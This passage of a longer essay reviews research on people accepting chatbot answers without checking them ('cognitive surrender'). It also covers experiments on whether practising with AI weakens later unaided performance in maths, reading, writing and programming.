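Statistical software calculates exactly, but this does little to protect someone who has set up the problem wrongly. It will run an unsuitable test flawlessly, and few people could estimate the result in their heads. It can also apply judgements that the user never made, such as how many false alarms are acceptable when it marks results as significant at the 5% level.

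GPS navigation is as specialised as a calculator, but it does nearly all of the wayfinding. Kelly and Burkell cite a review by Miola and colleagues, which found that people who used GPS more knew less about their surroundings and rated their own sense of direction lower. This is partly because people who navigate badly use GPS more. But if GPS also makes people worse at navigating, then even a specialised tool can weaken a skill when it takes over the whole task. Who sets up the problem would then matter more than how many kinds of task the tool can do.

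The differences in the table distinguish chatbots from calculators but not from human experts, so they do not show that chatbots are something new. A solicitor also decides what the legal problem is, explains it persuasively, has her own priorities and may give advice that her client cannot check. People have relied on such experts for centuries, and few think that lawyers have weakened the public's reasoning. Chatbots differ from solicitors mainly in cost and range. Most people see a solicitor a few times in their lives, about matters they could not handle alone, and do the rest of their thinking themselves. A chatbot is available at any hour for almost any question.

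Some writers don't draw a sharp line between calculators and AI. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner counts both as outsourcing but thinks AI takes it much further. His claim that people who rely on calculators lose fluency in arithmetic goes beyond what the school studies found. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, treats everything from the abacus to neural networks as a relationship between people and technology that can harm, improve or simply replace human mental work. The cases in the table support this approach, since the same calculator can be a problem for one child but not for another.

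### What better models would change

Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can set up the problem, and this is the difference most likely to last. It should grow as models get better at working out what people want, because people will have to think less about that before asking. It also explains the cases of the satnav and the child who cannot add, where the tool is accurate but the user may still fail to learn.

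Greater accuracy also cannot remove differences over priorities, so two perfectly informed advisers could still recommend different jobs to the same person. A company could reduce the problem by having its chatbot ask people what matters to them before advising them. Models will take on more kinds of work, including checking, but breadth ranks lower because there is less evidence that a broad tool causes a broad loss.

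The effect of fluent reasons is harder to predict, because better models will write more persuasively but more of their reasons will also be good. Much also depends on how companies present those reasons. Some questions will remain open to dispute however good the models get, but many of the questions people ask have a right answer.

The last difference is exactness, where models are already catching up with calculators on tasks whose answers can be checked. As they do, their users will have the same excuse for not checking that calculator users have, that the answer is nearly always right.

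## Accepting an AI's answer without checking it

People who don't check a source's answers because it is nearly always right will also accept its wrong ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave, who work at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, ran three experiments to find out how often people do this and how it affects their accuracy.

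### Surrender, offloading and trust

Surrendering to an AI differs from offloading part of a task to it in that the person no longer judges the result. The woman who read about the burglaries would be surrendering if she asked a chatbot whether the story was true and repeated its answer to her neighbours without checking it. Nave adds in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that people who surrender do not realise the AI has made the decision for them.

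Automation bias is an older term for trusting an automated aid too much. It covers errors such as following a satnav onto a closed road, or missing a closure because the satnav gave no warning. Surrender is broader because it also covers cases with no error, such as a student copying a correct answer without reading it.

Surrender is harder to separate from reasonable trust in an expert. Few patients check their doctor's diagnosis, and most would be unwise to overrule it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate source can be the best choice, so surrender is not always a mistake. But patients who can't check a diagnosis can still check the doctor's licence and specialty, and doctors will sometimes admit to being unsure. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education that a chatbot rarely says a subject is beyond it.

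After seeing a chatbot do one kind of task well, people can easily trust it too widely. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model that is good at detecting pneumonia on chest scans, which people may assume is good at diagnosis in general. Similarly, someone whose chatbot has repaired ten spreadsheets has good reason to trust it with another, but much less reason to trust its advice about a rash.

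### A third system of thinking

Psychologists often divide thinking into two kinds. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* gives the example of an educated adult, who can say what half of $100 is in a split second but needs effort to multiply 17 by 23. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the names System 1, for fast and intuitive thinking, and System 2, for slow and deliberate thinking. In a common version of the theory, System 1 suggests an answer, and System 2 steps in if something seems wrong. Fast thinking is often right, and Evans and Stanovich (2013), who helped develop the theory, consider it a fallacy to equate fast thinking with bad thinking.

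Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning done by an AI outside the brain. In offloading, as they describe it, System 2 stays active and uses the AI's output. In surrender, a person gives the question at most a moment's intuitive thought, passes it to System 3 and accepts its answer.

One objection to calling AI a third system of thinking is that a chatbot is a tool, not part of the mind. Systems 1 and 2 are meant to describe how one person thinks, whereas a chatbot runs on a company's computers and answers millions of people. Some philosophers count outside resources as part of thinking. *What Is a Cognitive System?* (Rupert, 2019) discusses Andy Clark's principle that people solve problems with whatever mix of resources takes the least effort. But that mix could include a notebook or a knowledgeable wife, so the principle gives no reason to reserve a third system for AI.

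Jim Shimabukuro, in a critique he wrote with help from the chatbot Claude, objects that Shaw and Nave list System 3's properties without giving a mechanism. He also argues that their theory predicts nothing beyond what automation bias already predicts. That seems right for the errors in their experiments, since following a chatbot's wrong answer is a standard case of automation bias.

Even the first two systems are in dispute. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Kahneman himself called them "fictitious characters". Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, argue that the two-system theory has fatal flaws, and *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026) mentions a proposal to speak of modes of processing instead of systems. But the experiments measured how people answered questions, so their results do not depend on how many systems the mind has.

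### The bat and the ball

Shaw and Nave used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The ball costs 5 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so x + (x + 1) = 1.10, which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20.

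Participants solved seven reworded problems of this kind. Some participants had a chatbot on the screen, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. For the bat-and-ball problem, the chatbot might justify the wrong answer by saying that taking $1 from $1.10 leaves 10 cents. Adding the two prices is enough to catch this mistake.

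The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. The other 238 got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave report this as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15.

These averages include problems on which people did not consult the chatbot. They consulted it on just over half, and then followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. A rough calculation suggests that following the wrong answers accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. When the chatbot was faulty, people did not consult it on 47.2% of problems. If they did as well on those as the group without a chatbot, which scored 45.8%, those problems would contribute 0.472 × 45.8 = 21.6 points to the average. People rejected the chatbot's wrong answer on 20.2% of the remaining problems, which would add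 at most 0.528 × 20.2 = 10.7 points. The total is 32.3%, close to the 31.5% that Shaw and Nave observed.

People followed four in five wrong answers, but the chatbot misled them less often than that, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. Someone who thought of 10 cents, asked the chatbot and saw "10 cents" would count as following it, though she would have made the same mistake alone.

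This problem also affects the paper's surrender rate. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers, Shaw and Nave classified 73.2% of responses to a faulty chatbot as surrender. In another 19.7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer and got the problem right, and in the rest they rejected it but got the problem wrong. The classification used only the final answers, so it would also count someone who worked hard on a problem and made the same mistake as the chatbot. The 15-point loss is better evidence of harm because the group without a chatbot shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway.

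People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average against 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not detectably less confident. Confidence matters because people usually rely on it to decide whether to check an answer. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

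### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could consult the chatbot on every problem but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure still solved 71.3% of problems when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

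People in a hurry consulted the chatbot about as often as the others and followed a similar share of its wrong answers, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. When they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely than the others to find the right one.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

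Because the same people got both the payment and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback may have mattered more, since it showed people that the chatbot was sometimes wrong. People rarely get such feedback in everyday life. For example, someone who takes a job on a chatbot's advice doesn't find out a minute later whether it was the right decision.

### How accurate a chatbot needs to be

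The results of the first experiment provide an estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be for access to it to help. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the problems, people gain 25 points on those and lose 15 on the rest, so the average change is 25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15. This is zero when p = 15/40, or 37.5%. Above that, access helps on average, as long as people rely on the chatbot as much as they did in the experiment. The chatbot in the experiment was right half the time, and access to it raised scores by an average of 5 points.

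A chatbot could help people while being wrong more often than right, partly because they got fewer than half of the problems right on their own and so had more to gain than to lose. They also rejected its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Someone who copied every answer would be as accurate as the chatbot, so she would benefit only if it was more accurate than she was.

The break-even point therefore depends on how well people do without help. The table applies the same calculation to the unrounded results of the first and third experiments.

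| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Payment and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers, but also raised the accuracy the chatbot needed to break even, meaning that people did as well with it as without it, from 31% to 53%. Trying harder improved their results without the chatbot even more, so they had less to gain from using it and more to lose. Both break-even points are rough because each person in the third experiment solved only one problem without the chatbot.

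The calculation also assumes that people's reliance stays the same, which is unlikely if chatbots improve. Suppose a chatbot gets 950 of 1,000 such problems right. People who relied on it as much as those in the first experiment would get about 690 right, compared with 458 on their own. People who copied every answer would get 950 right, so copying would be the best policy if only accuracy mattered.

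But they would also repeat all 50 of the chatbot's mistakes. If those problems were no harder than the others, people working alone would have got about 23 of them right. Surrender can therefore make people much more accurate overall while removing the check on the errors that remain. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm those errors do, which an average score does not measure. One wrong drug dose could kill someone, which is far worse than getting the price of a ball wrong 50 times.

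### Questions people could not answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) also tested how people respond to wrong answers from AI. They asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model they used was nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

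Few people are tempted by a particular wrong answer about the turtle's colour, so those who give the AI's wrong answer probably got it from the AI. This design avoids a weakness of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have wrong answers that people find tempting without any AI.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the three later experiments, among people with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned correct answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, it was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it.

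Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice less often and got more questions right. When every question included a reminder of the payment, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without AI facing the same stakes declined 41% of the time. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people with no money at stake again almost stopped saying they didn't know.

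Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with research on human advice, which finds that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because people in their experiments could see the AI's answer before forming their own.

The participants' trust was also more reasonable than their scores suggest. They had no warning that the model was bad at these questions, and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered all but the hardest one correctly. The experiments do not show how often people with a reliable chatbot would still say "I don't know", because no participant had an AI that was usually right. They do support Shaw and Nave's finding that people become more confident with AI even when its answers are wrong.

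It is less clear why people accept the answers. They may trust AI in general, mistake fluent writing for knowledge, or find it easier to commit to an answer once they have one. A chatbot's humanlike manner might also contribute, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test this.

### Checking at work

Laboratory participants have little reason to care about solving a puzzle such as the price of a ball. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 uses and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%), by which they mostly meant setting clear goals, improving their requests and checking the AI's output.

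People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Halving the odds turns a 60% chance into about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with odds about 30% higher. Lee and colleagues detected no difference related to people's general trust in AI after accounting for their confidence about the particular task.

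The workers' explanations suggest that whether they check an AI's answer depends largely on their jobs. A sales representative with a daily quota said he used AI to work faster and had little time to think about the results. A pharmacist checked a document carefully because a mistake could have gotten her suspended. Others wanted to check but didn't know enough about the subject to tell whether the AI was right.

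A survey like this can record only the thinking that people notice and remember. If Nave is right that people surrender without realising it, they can't reliably report doing so. Some respondents may also have claimed more critical thinking than they did, especially since the survey began with examples of it. Critical thinking can also be underestimated, because someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have read it closely and found nothing to improve.

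Most workers also said thinking tasks took less effort with AI. Lee and colleagues point out that this could mean the workers thought less, that the AI did some of the thinking, or that the workers thought just as much but had help. Some may have confused saving effort in general with thinking less critically.

The survey also cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to check less. People may be most confident in AI on easy tasks, where there is little to check. Lee and colleagues did not assess the quality of the finished work, so they could not tell sensible trust from carelessness. They still see a danger in checking only when the stakes are high. Most work is routine, and someone who never questions routine answers may be out of practice when an important one is wrong.

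## Whether people do worse once the AI is taken away

A person who is out of practice may not find out until she has to do the work alone. Her results with a chatbot depend partly on the chatbot, so they can be a poor guide to how well she will do without it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles and let some of them ask for help during the middle part of the session. They used each person's performance in that part to predict that person's later performance without help. On average, the predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for people who had not.

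In most experiments on this question, researchers randomly choose who practises with AI and who practises without it, then give everyone the same test with no AI. If the AI users do worse, a single test at the end doesn't show whether they lost some ability or gained less than the others did.

### Fractions with a chatbot at hand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, 354 people worked through fraction problems that progressed from ones like 5/6 − 1/3 to ones like (3/4 − 1/2) × (1/3 + 1/6). About half of them had a chatbot for the first twelve problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the chatbot disappeared, and everyone did three more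 problems unaided. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

Those who had practised with the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. The chatbot group also skipped more of these problems, 20% compared with 11%.

Some or all of this gap may come from which participants Liu and colleagues excluded. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could copy the chatbot's answers and stay in. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot. If both groups began with the same share of people who could not do fractions, about 44 more should have left the AI group. In the extreme case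 where all 44 scored zero on the final problems, the other 141 would have averaged 0.57 × 185 ÷ 141 = 0.75, as good as the group without AI.

Liu and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 new people. This time everyone did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them. The analysis left out about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other group. People without the chatbot had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so that both groups lost something from the screen, in case that was distracting. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, but chance alone would rarely produce a 6-point gap.

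The last experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People read two short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without the chatbot, then three without it.

| Experiment | People counted | Correct, after AI | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
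| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The evidence that people did worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily. In the corrected fraction experiment, which was the largest, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the reading experiment, but it comes from roughly 20 skipped questions in one group and a handful in the other.

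Skipping also accounts for some of the drop in correct answers, since skipped problems counted as wrong. In the corrected fraction experiment, people who had used AI correctly answered about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the others.

### Damage or missed practice

The control group, who had no chatbot, may have done better because they had more practice. They had just solved a series of problems by hand, and many of the others had not. These results therefore don't necessarily mean that AI damaged anyone's ability.

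That practice was directly useful on the test. One of the test's three fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems, and another contained the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. Someone who had worked out during practice that this sum is 11/12 could reuse it on both problems, while someone who had copied the final answer, 11/20, could reuse that on one at most.

Liu and colleagues also report that people who mainly asked the chatbot for answers did worse on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start. This drop may reflect harder problems rather than a loss of ability, since the easy problems took one step each and two of the three final problems took more. The group without AI did about equally well on both sets, perhaps because practice made up for the extra difficulty.

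Liu and colleagues did not also include a group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated, such as watching a film, instead of practising. Such a group could help show whether using the AI did harm or only took the place of practice. If the film group then did better than the AI users, something about using the AI would have set people back. The AI would have done nothing worse than replace practice if the film group did no better.

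Missed practice explains the reading results less well, because answering five questions is unlikely to make an adult a much better reader, although it could have taught people how to handle that type of question. People may also have resented doing the work themselves for no extra pay just after losing a chatbot that did it for them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so ordinary effort feels slow.

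The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that people with AI help miss out on practice. The 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. In the middle 20 minutes, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI, which was always right, tell them the position of one object. By the end, all the groups were placing more objects correctly per minute than at the start. The average gain was 1.95 objects per minute for people who had no AI, 1.66 for those offered help for a larger fraction of a point, and 1.32 for those offered it for a smaller fraction. Chance could explain these differences, but if they are real, help slowed people's improvement without making them worse than before.

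Which explanation is right matters little for a beginner, who ends up without the skill either way, but it matters more for someone who already has the skill. An accountant who lets a chatbot do her fractions for an afternoon misses some practice, but she probably didn't need it.

### Answers and hints

At the end of the corrected fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had mainly asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. The remaining 12% said they had not used the chatbot, and they solved 89%.

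People chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the results are not enough to conclude that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the chatbot practised in much the same way as the group without one but outscored it by 12 percentage points, and a chatbot they did not use can hardly have caused that. People who asked for answers scored 12 points below the group without a chatbot, and differences in character or effort could also explain that gap. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those results are weak evidence of how hard someone is willing to work.

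Random assignment avoids this difficulty. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school to different versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

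One version of the chatbot worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give a full answer. Teachers supplied the tutoring version with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. A third set of classes had only books and notes. The table gives estimated scores out of 100, based on figures from Bastani and colleagues.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
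|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and had little effect on exam scores.

The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. When the researchers asked the ordinary one for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. If its errors had taught students wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found little sign of this and concluded that copying did more harm than the errors. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on school maths, but copying would still do harm, and students would have more reason to do it.

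Students with the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the tutoring version thought it had helped them do better, but it had not. A student who relies on her own sense of progress may therefore see no reason to change how she uses a chatbot.

AI hints can sometimes improve learning, not just avoid harming it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people practised algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned more than those with no help, and the researchers detected no difference between the two kinds of hint. The Turkish students without AI had their books and notes, which may be why the tutoring chatbot gave less of an advantage there.

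### Studying, programming and writing

The longest gap between practice and test in these experiments was 45 days, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025). Barcaui gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a short presentation about artificial intelligence, randomly assigning them to work with or without ChatGPT. When 85 of them later took a surprise test, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%.

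The ChatGPT group also studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this statistically, the gap in test scores fell from 11 points to 6.5, so some of the loss seems to have come from studying less. A student might accept scoring 11 points lower on a surprise test if it saved her two and a half hours of studying.

Nobody in the experiment checked whether the students told to avoid AI had done so, though any cheating would probably have made the gap look smaller. Students also took no test straight after the presentations, so the ChatGPT group may have forgotten more or may have learned less to begin with. Barcaui's graphs show that group forgetting faster, but Barcaui drew them assuming that both groups started with perfect scores.

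Programmers need to understand code without AI help because they often have to repair it when the AI cannot. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. The AI users scored lower on a quiz afterwards. The loss was greatest for those who had the assistant write the code for them, according to the summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Wu and colleagues add that the participants who used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking still learned.

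Oertel and colleagues ran a related experiment in which 35 people, from students to professional developers, each wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot. They then had to find errors that the researchers had planted in both. On average, people found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone and finished the search 20% faster. But they had written the code much faster with the chatbot, so whether it saved time overall would depend on how often they had to return to that code. Only 36% said they understood the code they had written alone better. The experiment tested how well people knew a particular program, so it doesn't show whether using a chatbot made them worse programmers.

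In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the best-known study of writing, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. As Oertel and colleagues summarise it, people using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, and felt the least ownership of their essays. They remained less engaged in a later session, when they wrote without ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues called this kind of effect "cognitive debt".

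The study's small sample is an obvious weakness, and Liu and colleagues list it among the work with this limitation. Only 18 people took part in the last session, the one that matters for unaided writing. The brain recordings are also hard to interpret. People who let ChatGPT write for them do less of the writing, so their brains should show less activity linked to it. A weaker signal also need not mean worse thinking, since a practised person may need less effort to do a task well. The claim that ChatGPT makes people worse writers needs evidence from what they write without it.

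### When AI users learned more

In an American experiment with ordinary chatbots, the AI users learned more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms could use any AI tool, and the rest could use none. Everyone then took a short test, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

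On the first test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later, students without AI averaged 49.5%, and the advantage was still 5.1 points. Students who had been given access to AI also wrote later essays that were clearer and kept closer to the question, although the improvement in overall quality could have been due to chance.

Some of the gain on the first test came from cheating. Students in the AI rooms were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the test rules, for example by looking something up. Students who cheated scored 17.4 points higher than those who didn't, so Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for 2.2 of the 6.7 points gained (0.126 × 17.4), leaving most of the gain. The difference a week later suggests that the gain was largely real.

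Time on the task helps explain why these students did better after using AI while Barcaui's did worse. Both groups at Middlebury spent about 33 minutes on the task and had little else to do in the laboratory. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. Outside a laboratory, they might have finished early. Contractor and Reyes likewise note that their result measures learning per minute, and that people who use AI to save time may learn less in total.

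The AI also took over different kinds of work. In the fraction experiments, it could do the same calculations that the test would measure. At Middlebury, it mostly explained ideas or drafted sentences, while the knowledge test covered facts and mechanisms. A student who spends less time drafting and more time reading may well know more facts.

Contractor and Reyes checked the chat logs to see what students had asked ChatGPT for. Of the students in the AI rooms who used it, 49% mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, and 32% mainly had it do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote much better essays on the first day, but a week later, without ChatGPT, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it. Students who asked for explanations appeared to keep more of their advantage on the knowledge test. But as with the fraction problems, students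 chose how to use the chatbot, and the groups were small.

The gains were smallest among students with the lowest grades or entrance-exam scores, whose test results barely changed. The students attended a selective college, most had used AI before, and they could win money for good answers. They may therefore have been better than most people at using a chatbot as a tutor, and more motivated to do so.

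Carefully designed AI tutors have also done well. In a college physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students work on problems in class instead of listening to a lecture. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that tutors instructed to follow good teaching practice can do better than such classes. But as Contractor and Reyes point out, such comparisons test AI against one good way of teaching, so they don't show how much students would have learned by studying as they usually do.

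Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 57th percentile. Losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner, as the ordinary chatbot did in Turkey, while gains often came from those in which it acted as a coach. Experiments therefore have not shown that AI is bad for learning in general.

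### Changing how people use the chatbot

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues tested whether changing how people use AI changes how well they do afterwards. They had 704 people in the UK practise fractions and then take a test with new numbers. Their chatbot offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only to people who asked for one.

People who practised with this chatbot scored 62% on the test, compared with 65% for people who had no AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that the chatbot was harmless, because the results are also consistent with a loss as big as the one in Liu and colleagues' corrected experiment. Fewer than 40% of the people who practised with this chatbot ever asked it for a complete answer, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' AI group had used theirs mainly for answers. Having to ask explicitly may have discouraged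 some people.

Maier and colleagues told people beforehand that the test would measure what they could do without AI, which may also have helped. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who used an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost vanished when people knew about the test in advance, even though they still had to use the aid.

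Some participants also received short written feedback after each practice problem. It described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice next time, but did not tell them to ask for less help. People who got this feedback had about half the odds of requesting a complete answer. On the test, the two groups with feedback scored 67% and 64%, compared with 62% and 58% for the two that had the chatbot but no feedback. The evidence that feedback improved scores is modest, and people who received it only did about the same as those who had practised without AI.

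The feedback seems to have worked by weakening the habit of requesting complete answers. After requesting one complete answer, people without feedback requested the next one too 69.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% for people with feedback. About the same share of both groups requested at least one complete answer.

Other participants earned 10 points for a correct solution if they had asked the chatbot for no more than guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the answer. This system made people use the chatbot less often, but it did not improve their test scores or clearly reduce their requests for complete answers. The points were worth no money, so a larger reward might have had more effect. Still, the result suggests that people told to use AI less may give up helpful requests along with harmful ones.

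### Who does the thinking that the test measures

How much people use AI is a poor guide to how well they will do without it. After accounting for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found no link between how often people asked for help and how much they improved. The share of time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help was a better predictor. Among otherwise average people, one more minute of independent work during the 20-minute middle stage was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end.

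*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, detected no reliable differences by discipline, length of study, type of task or version of the model. There may be differences too small for it to detect, but the result gives no reason to think that better models will solve the problem by themselves.

The best predictor of how people do without the AI is whether they still did the thinking that the later test measures when they had it. People who asked for the answers to fraction problems skipped the calculation that the test required. Students at Middlebury could let ChatGPT draft their sentences and still learn the facts, but the essays of those who let it write for them were no better a week later. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey also fits this pattern, since it left students to take the final steps themselves.

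Much of the evidence for this still comes from people who chose how to use AI. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who enjoyed thinking and felt confident about fractions asked for fewer answers and scored higher on the test. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, each 10-point rise in the share of practice problems on which someone requested the answer was associated with 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. The experiments on the Turkish classes and on feedback give stronger support because they randomly assigned who got the help that discouraged copying. Neither experiment involved a personal decision, such as whether to change jobs, where it is harder to say which part of the thinking counts as practice.

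Asking for hints instead of answers is not enough to ensure that someone learns, because they can keep asking until the hints give away the whole solution. Maier and colleagues note that learners who kept clicking for help in older tutoring software until it revealed the answer tended to learn less. Someone who struggles with a problem for ten minutes and then asks for the full solution may have practised more than someone who asks for a hint straight away.

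## What happens over months and years

Several of those experiments ended within an hour, and the longest gap between practice and test was 45 days. A girl who starts using a chatbot for homework at thirteen may keep using it until she leaves school. Over that time, the effects could fade if she learns from bad exam results that copying doesn't help, or grow if each topic she skips makes the next one harder. To find out, researchers have turned to school records, which cover years but make it harder to tell what caused a change.

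### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) in one county in central China from September 2022 to June 2025. The local education bureau supplied the students' monthly closed-book exam results and, for most students, their homework scores and the time between opening an assignment online and handing it in. Almost none of the students used generative AI in 2022. In a June 2025 survey that asked when they had started using it, about 80% said they used it.

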